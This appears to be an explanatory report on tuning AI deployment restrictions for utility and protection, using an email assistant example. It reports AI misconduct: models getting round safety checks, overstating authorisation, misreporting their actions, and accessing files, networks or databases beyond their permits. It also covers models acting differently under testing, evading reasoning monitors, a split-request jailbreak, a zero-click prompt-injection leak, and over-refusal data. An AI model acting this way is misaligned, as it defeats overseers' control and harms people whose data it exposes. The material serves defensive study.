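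In Wybitul's example from the biology of disease-causing organisms, anyone can get basic knowledge. Users must pass an identity check to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and must have a biosafety certificate to get answers about the surface proteins of viruses.

Wybitul argues that this is a strict improvement if the provider applies it only to requests it would otherwise refuse. A legitimate user can still accept the refusal, or can complete the check and get an answer. That holds for utility, but the argument is weaker for protection, because any newly answered request might come from a verified user who has bad intentions or has lost control of their account. Wybitul replies that strict enough checks would deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, but the paper is a high-level proposal and doesn't test this.

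Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user, but it establishes only the user's name, not their purpose. It is mainly useful for discouraging misuse and helping investigators afterwards. A biosafety certificate is better evidence of a legitimate purpose, but equivalent certificates don't exist everywhere, so some genuine researchers would need manual approval. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

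Harmful and harmless work can also require the same knowledge. Wybitul suggests dividing dangerous projects into components, such as obtaining, growing and purifying an organism, and restricting those that mostly serve harmful uses. But some components may be essential to both kinds of work. If the provider restricts these, students and doctors will need certificates for ordinary work, and if it doesn't, attackers can freely ask for help with them.

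Classifier errors also cause problems, although a false alarm now leads to a request for verification instead of a final refusal. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's public chatbot concern the biology of disease-causing organisms, and considers verification for all of them a small burden. If a classifier caught all of these queries and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, more than half of its requests for verification would go to people who had asked about something else. The low average also obscures the burden on biologists, who might face a check on much of their work. None of the three kinds of classifier that Wybitul discusses has test results for this use.

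OpenAI and Anthropic already use simpler versions of verified access. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that the model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

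Daybreak shows how a provider can loosen different restrictions separately. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledges that the company's ordinary filters can block legitimate defensive work. One level of access removes those filters. The model itself still refuses some requests, such as attacking a live system to test its security, so another level provides a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI also does the reverse, training Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

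Anthropic gives different groups of users the same model with different filters. This is cheaper than training a separate model for each group, which Wybitul considers impractical for dozens of categories. However, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain organisations in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Defenders elsewhere face many of the same attackers, so restricting access by country can leave them worse protected. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes.

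Verified access protects against hostile users, but it would do little for the consulting firm's main problem, which is hostile documents. The firm's employees already log in, and an attacker who hides an instruction in an email acts through an honest employee's account.

### Approval by a person

The firm can guard against hostile documents by requiring a person to approve each risky action before software carries it out. This keeps the function and adds a short delay. It works only if people read what they approve, and evidence from older software suggests that many do not.

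*Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 phone users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings about a site's encryption, and Firefox users continued past 33%. For warnings about malicious software and phishing, about a quarter were ignored in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

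These figures don't directly measure how often people approve by habit. Many encryption warnings are false alarms, so continuing is often the right decision. People also don't ignore all warnings equally, since the rates differed by browser and by type of warning. Neither study involved language models, but the results give the firm good reason not to assume that an approval means somebody has read the message.

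Careful reading is harder to sustain when attacks are rare. Suppose each employee approves ten messages a day and one in 10,000 contains a leak caused by an attacker. An employee would see one about once in 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. Almost all the other approvals would be correct even if the employee paid little attention.

The firm can measure how often employees catch problems by adding test messages that contain an obvious problem and blocking them from being sent, even if approved. If employees approve 20 of 50 such messages, they catch 60% of obvious problems and probably a smaller share of subtle ones. The firm can then ask for approval less often, for example only when a message contains material from a confidential file or goes to a new recipient. Employees would have fewer messages to read, but the rule that selects them could miss an attack.

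The approval screen must also show the action itself, such as the full message and its recipients, because the model's description may be wrong. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports about its own actions would have undermined approval in the same way.

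### Passing blocked requests to a weaker model

A deployer can send a blocked request to a less capable model, so the user gets a lower-quality answer instead of a refusal. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it deliberately made the filters strict and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the requests they caught. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5.1 works the same way on most interfaces. Its filters flagged Anthropic's cyber tests so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1's performance on them nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

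The loss of quality from using a weaker model can be large. In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic recommended to verified defenders until they could get Mythos, succeeded in 52.4%. A defender who needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable would get many more wrong answers from Opus 5. Ordinary users may lose much less, because a weaker model can still answer simple questions well.

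Rerouting can also inflate the SCR, because a session may count as complete even when a weaker model's answers fall below the function's minimum. Public comparisons have a similar problem. OpenAI has pointed out that Fable 5.2's results on one leaderboard exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A deployer should include such tasks in its own measurements, because its users will have to work with the fallback model's answers.

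Attackers can also use two models together. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known attacks. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational, and Fable answered them. Six of these sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, which would mean that Fable adds little danger.

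Using a weaker model works only when the harm requires a capable one. The consulting firm's assistant could leak a contract by copying it into an email, which almost any model can do. A weaker model might also be more likely to follow a hidden instruction.

### Accepting a documented residual risk

If a risk remains after all this, with the chosen restriction in place, the firm can decide to accept this residual risk. It should record which attack is still possible, how hard testers tried to find others, who would be harmed and who approved the decision, and set a date for reconsidering the decision. If the firm had called the harm unacceptable, it must openly withdraw that judgement, because accepting the risk would contradict its own definition of a severe vulnerability.

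One reason to accept some risk is that no useful system is free of it. Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cyber filters as extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had found that the model could sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers told it to try. A deployer that demanded certainty that a system was safe could release neither. Refusing to run an assistant can also create risks, for example if employees turn to public chatbots that the firm can't monitor.

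People outside the deployment may also benefit. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching for flaws in Firefox. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla fixes those flaws, including people who have never used a language model.

The main counterargument is that the people who accept the risk are often not the people who bear it. Suppose the email assistant saves the consulting firm £400,000 a year, and a serious leak would cost the firm £500,000 and its clients £4.5 million.

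| Chance of a leak per year | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| 10% | £500,000 | £50,000 |

At 10%, the assistant does more harm than good, but the firm still expects to gain £350,000 a year. The firm would therefore make the wrong decision if it counted only its own losses. Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation, but the clients still bear most of the risk, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

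The firm could tell clients about the assistant and let them keep their messages out of it. This gives up some utility, but it lets clients decline a risk that the firm would otherwise impose on them. Developers of powerful general models can't offer this choice to everyone at risk. If someone used such a model to attack a hospital, the patients would have had no say in the developer's decision to release it. A model's own conduct can also endanger people before its release. Rai reports that one of OpenAI's experimental models accessed the database of an Australian health system. People whose details are in such a database are exposed to a test they never agreed to.

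The probabilities are also unreliable for the worst harms. The firm can estimate how often an employee sends a message to the wrong person, because that happens regularly. It has no such record for a new kind of attack, so the 2% in the table could easily be 10%. Accepting residual risk is easiest to defend when the possible harm is limited and reversible and falls mainly on people who have agreed to it, and hardest when the harm to outsiders would be severe and irreversible, even if its estimated probability is low.

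### Withholding the system

If nobody can justify the remaining risk, the deployer should not run the system. Users then lose even the functions that caused no problem, so the deployer should first check whether it can release those separately.

GPT-6.1 Astra was harder to divide in this way, because the problem was how the model behaved during ordinary work. OpenAI had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But in some tests it carried on without asking permission or relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Persistence is part of what makes such a model useful, but it can also lead the model to exceed the limits a user has set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

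Conduct is hard to judge from a single test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the previous version, describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A later model may also behave better partly because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of Anthropic's test scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1, but it also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

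Withholding a model need not be permanent. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned to the market in July 2026, after a jailbreak technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls. The problem was a missing defence against misuse, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but less than two months after shelving it, the company launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, OpenAI also tightened its limits on high-risk cyber requests because the new model was more capable. Those limits restrict outputs and do not address the conduct that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

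Keeping a model from the public also doesn't make it harmless, because its developer may still train and test it. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

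## Recognising and correcting a wrong setting in use

Suppose the consulting firm releases its email assistant with a filter that met every minimum in testing. The setting may still be wrong, because employees will ask for things that nobody tested and attackers will try new methods. Employees hindered by a filter that is too strict can complain, but people who benefit from one that is too loose have good reason to keep quiet.

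### Signs that a restriction is too strict

People often reword a request after it is refused. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examined how users reacted to refusals by 15 chat models in two public collections of conversations. A language model classified the 3,046 messages users sent after a refusal. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the chat model into answering. Such attempts made up 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer. The study covers only prompts with some sign of risk, so many of the refusals were presumably correct.

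A user who rewords a blocked request still wants an answer, but that doesn't mean the assistant should give one. Whether the second attempt succeeds is more informative. If the assistant blocks "kill the Tuesday meeting" and accepts "cancel the Tuesday meeting", the filter was probably reacting to the word "kill".

Some evidence also links abandoned sessions to refusals. Chat models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer almost identical prompts, largely by chance, and Kireyev used this variation to estimate the effect of a refusal. Thirteen combinations of model and collection had enough data. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, so an office might get quite different figures.

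A simple comparison of blocked and unblocked sessions can exaggerate how often blocking makes users leave. Koala 13B users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. People also leave when they have what they came for. For example, an employee may find the right email and close the assistant. The firm should therefore count only sessions that end straight after a block, and compare them with sessions that began with similar requests.

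Employees may move to tools that nobody oversees. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use of it. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, nearly a third of employees said that neither a ban at work nor the threat of disciplinary action would stop them from using AI.

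But employees have other reasons to use personal tools. Dynamic Business reports a Gartner survey from early 2026 in which 88% of employees with approved AI also used personal AI tools for work, mainly to save time. The firm would learn little from finding that its staff do the same, and more from seeing a sudden rise in personal use after it tightens a filter.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 is better evidence that restrictions can cause such moves. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor bridges, which help people reach an anonymity network. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), the searches returned to their earlier level after the ban ended. But the ban removed a whole service, so it doesn't show how many people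 would leave over an occasional false block.

Requests for exemptions have the weakest evidence, mainly individual cases, but they are useful because they identify the task that fails. For example, if an employee asks for the filter to be off during a fraud inquiry, the firm knows to check how the filter affects that work. The number of requests is a poor measure of how many people have the problem, since asking takes effort and may attract suspicion.

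### False alarms in OpenAI's Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, had classifiers that looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the system rerouted traffic they flagged to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

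In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on a technology forum, a paying user complained that Codex had become slower and felt different during the afternoon of 12 February. The user had turned on logging and posted a log entry showing GPT-5.2 as the responding model. The user later wrote that the problem had returned despite a completed identity check.

The log is good evidence that a different model answered, but doesn't establish a false alarm, because the post doesn't describe the work and the poster only guessed that the cyber classifiers were responsible. A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, also complained of false triggers without giving an example. Together with OpenAI's acknowledgement, these accounts make some false alarms very likely but don't show how common they were.

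The remedy also burdened legitimate users. People who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining a programme called Trusted Access, which let individuals verify their identity and companies apply for a whole team. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on each request, so that one false alarm should no longer affect a user's unrelated work.

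A clearer false alarm occurred that summer. Daniel Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a personal blog post based on Codex's public issue tracker, reports that an update on 9 July changed the instructions of an automatic safety reviewer. The reviewer then flagged ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft, and the update was removed within four days. In August, Vaughan's *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) listed six similar reports in which everyday programming words such as "token" and "sync" appeared to trigger the classifier.

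*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such errors can occur, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems. Three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 21.8% when students said they had permission and 11.6% when they did not. Removing the statements about permission from the first group of requests reduced its rate to 13.7%.

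Campbell and colleagues point out that a student can reword a request, but an automated agent may fail and still report the task as complete. A firm that looked only for repeated rewording would miss these failures.

### Why weak protection is harder to notice

A filter can record what it blocks, but when an attack gets through, the log may contain only an ordinary request and an ordinary answer, and the victim may not know about it. A month without reported leaks could mean that the filter works, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed a leak.

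Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats, had a flaw of this kind in 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as a combination of Copilot's abilities to read incoming email, retrieve internal documents and produce output that contacted an outside address. An email from a stranger could therefore make Copilot send internal information out of the organisation. Reading email and retrieving documents are central to Copilot's purpose, so Microsoft could hardly remove those functions.

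Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both recorded that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. The Decoder reports that the user never saw the hidden instructions. Aim Security, a company that looks for such weaknesses, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft.

TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through the affected applications. A repair was reportedly ready in April 2025, but engineers found more vulnerabilities in May and delayed it. In June, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products, that customers did not need to do anything and that it was adding further defences.

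Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, which is reassuring because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where the company can look for traces. A customer's own records would have been weaker evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research function, where the agent sent its request from the provider's servers, so a leak might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or the employer's computers.

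The consulting firm can look for leaks without waiting for a complaint. It can check which outside addresses the assistant contacts, and whether drafts contain material from files unrelated to the conversation. It can also plant a fake contract with a distinctive phrase and search outgoing messages for that phrase. This search would miss a leak that disguised the phrase or didn't include the fake contract, so the firm should also give outside researchers an easy way to report a flaw.

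### Finding and correcting the error

If the firm suspects a severe vulnerability, it should switch off the affected function before investigating. Otherwise, it can follow six steps:

1. Draw separate random samples of blocked and allowed requests.
2. Have people label each request as legitimate or an attack.
3. Estimate the rates of false blocks and missed attacks.
4. Compare each required function with its minimum.
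5. Change one setting.
6. Repeat the tests of both utility and protection.

The people who label the requests shouldn't know what the filter decided, because this could influence their labels. They may need to ask the employee what a request was for. Two people should label some of the same requests to see how often they agree. The firm must also limit who reads the requests, since they contain private correspondence.

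Software can help identify refusals, and Kireyev puts the cost at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. But the software makes mistakes. Kireyev's two automatic judges agreed on 89% of first answers overall, but for GPT-4o mini on general traffic, of the conversations that the first judge classified as refused, the second classified 82% as answered. Partial refusals were probably the main reason. Deciding whether a request was legitimate is even harder.

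Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and the labels come out as follows.

| Filter's decision | Requests | Sample | Legitimate in sample | Attacks in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Allowed | 99,000 | 2,000 | 1,999 | 1 |

Scaling up the first row gives about 900 false blocks and 100 blocked attacks. The filter wrongly blocks about 0.9% of legitimate requests, and the sample is large enough to make this figure fairly precise. Scaling up the second row gives an estimate of about 50 missed attacks, which would be about a third of all attacks. But this estimate is based on one attack in a sample of 2,000, which is consistent with anything from 1 to about 280 missed attacks in the month, or a miss rate from about 1% to more than 70%.

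The firm can get a more useful estimate by sampling where a missed attack would do the most harm. Suppose 5,000 of the allowed requests produced a message to an outsider. If the firm labels 2,000 of these and again finds one attack, the 5,000 plausibly contain at most about 14 missed attacks. People may fail to recognise some attacks, so the firm still needs skilled testers to measure the AFR directly.

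The overall rates don't show which function is performing badly. In Campbell and colleagues' study, the models refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against attack and none about analysing logs. The firm should therefore check its four functions separately. Suppose it also requires an AFR of at least 0.97 and gets the results below.

| Setting | Complete searches | Correct summaries | Usable drafts | Correct invitations | AFR |
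|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 97% | 95% | 50% | 97% | 0.97 |
| Current filter | 94% | 96% | 56% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Looser threshold | 98% | 96% | 57% | 98% | 0.92 |
| Suspicious messages listed separately | 98% | 96% | 56% | 98% | 0.98 |

Only search is below its minimum, because the filter removes suspicious messages before the model reads them. A looser threshold would correct this but let too many attackers succeed. In the last row, the threshold stays the same and ordinary software lists the suspicious messages for the employee to open. This restores search without weakening protection, because the model still doesn't read those messages.

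If the firm had loosened the threshold and rewritten the system prompt at the same time, it wouldn't have known which change lowered the AFR. Changing one setting at a time takes longer but avoids this problem. In an emergency, the firm may have to make several changes at once and work out later which it needs.

### Changes made after complaints or incidents

The firm can learn from complaints which requests its filter blocks, but not which attacks it stops. In the example, employees would like the looser threshold because it fixes search, and only the attack test would show that the share of attackers who succeed had risen from 2% to 8%. The threshold applies to everyone, so loosening it for a few employees with a good reason loosens it for attackers too. Some complaints may come from attackers, who would benefit from a weaker filter.

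The firm should therefore repeat the attack test after any loosening, even if every complaint was justified. Testers need to look for new attacks, because the ones most likely to succeed against the looser setting may be ones nobody tried against the old one.

After a leak, a firm is under pressure to tighten restrictions and can easily overlook the loss of utility. Suppose a draft discloses a confidential price, and the firm responds by blocking every draft that mentions a sum of money. If 40% of drafts legitimately mention one, and the rest are as good as before, the share of requests that produce a usable draft falls from 56% to about 34%. This is well below the 50% minimum for drafting, but the firm may notice only that the leaks have stopped. A utility test before release would have caught the problem, as a test with ordinary code uploads might have caught the one in the Codex update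 in July.

Tightening doesn't guarantee better protection either. An attacker could get the assistant to write the price in words, and Microsoft's first attempts to block the Copilot attack failed. A successful repair may also leave other weaknesses. In August 2025, two months after the first flaw was made public, STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) described a different flaw that could disclose information. It was rated 7.5 for severity and was not known to have been exploited. The firm should therefore test both the attack it has just blocked and others that use the same functions.

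### When to check again

Some changes should trigger a new check even if nobody has complained.

| Change | How utility may fall | How protection may fall |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It refuses requests that the old one answered | It follows hidden instructions that the old one ignored |
| New tool | The filter blocks unfamiliar commands | Data has another way to leave the firm |
| New data source | The filter misjudges unfamiliar documents | The model reads more hostile or confidential text |
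| New user group | Its normal work resembles an attack | More people can misuse the system or lose control of an account |
| New attack | The firm overreacts | The existing filter misses it |

The firm may not know that the model has changed. The Codex user discovered the switch only by reading a log, so the firm should record the name of the responding model with every answer and investigate any unexpected name. The firm should also check the same model whenever its instructions change. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that models tended to refuse more harmless tasks when the prompt didn't insist on an answer.

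A new tool or data source can make existing functions dangerous. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't contact outside addresses has fewer ways to leak what it finds. If the firm later adds web browsing, it should test the assistant as a whole, because separate tests of email and browsing could miss an attack that uses both.

The effect of a setting also depends on the users. Kireyev estimated that a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample of riskier conversations. If the firm extends its assistant from consultants to its legal team, it can't assume that the earlier results will hold for the lawyers.

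Changes can also be too gradual for anyone to notice. In Kireyev's largest sets of conversations, the refusal rate tripled during the period studied. Almost all of the conversations in each set used one fixed version of a model, so the users' requests had probably changed. Kireyev suggests repeating the measurement regularly, for example every quarter. The firm could do the same with its own samples and attack tests, and check sooner if researchers publish an attack on a similar assistant.
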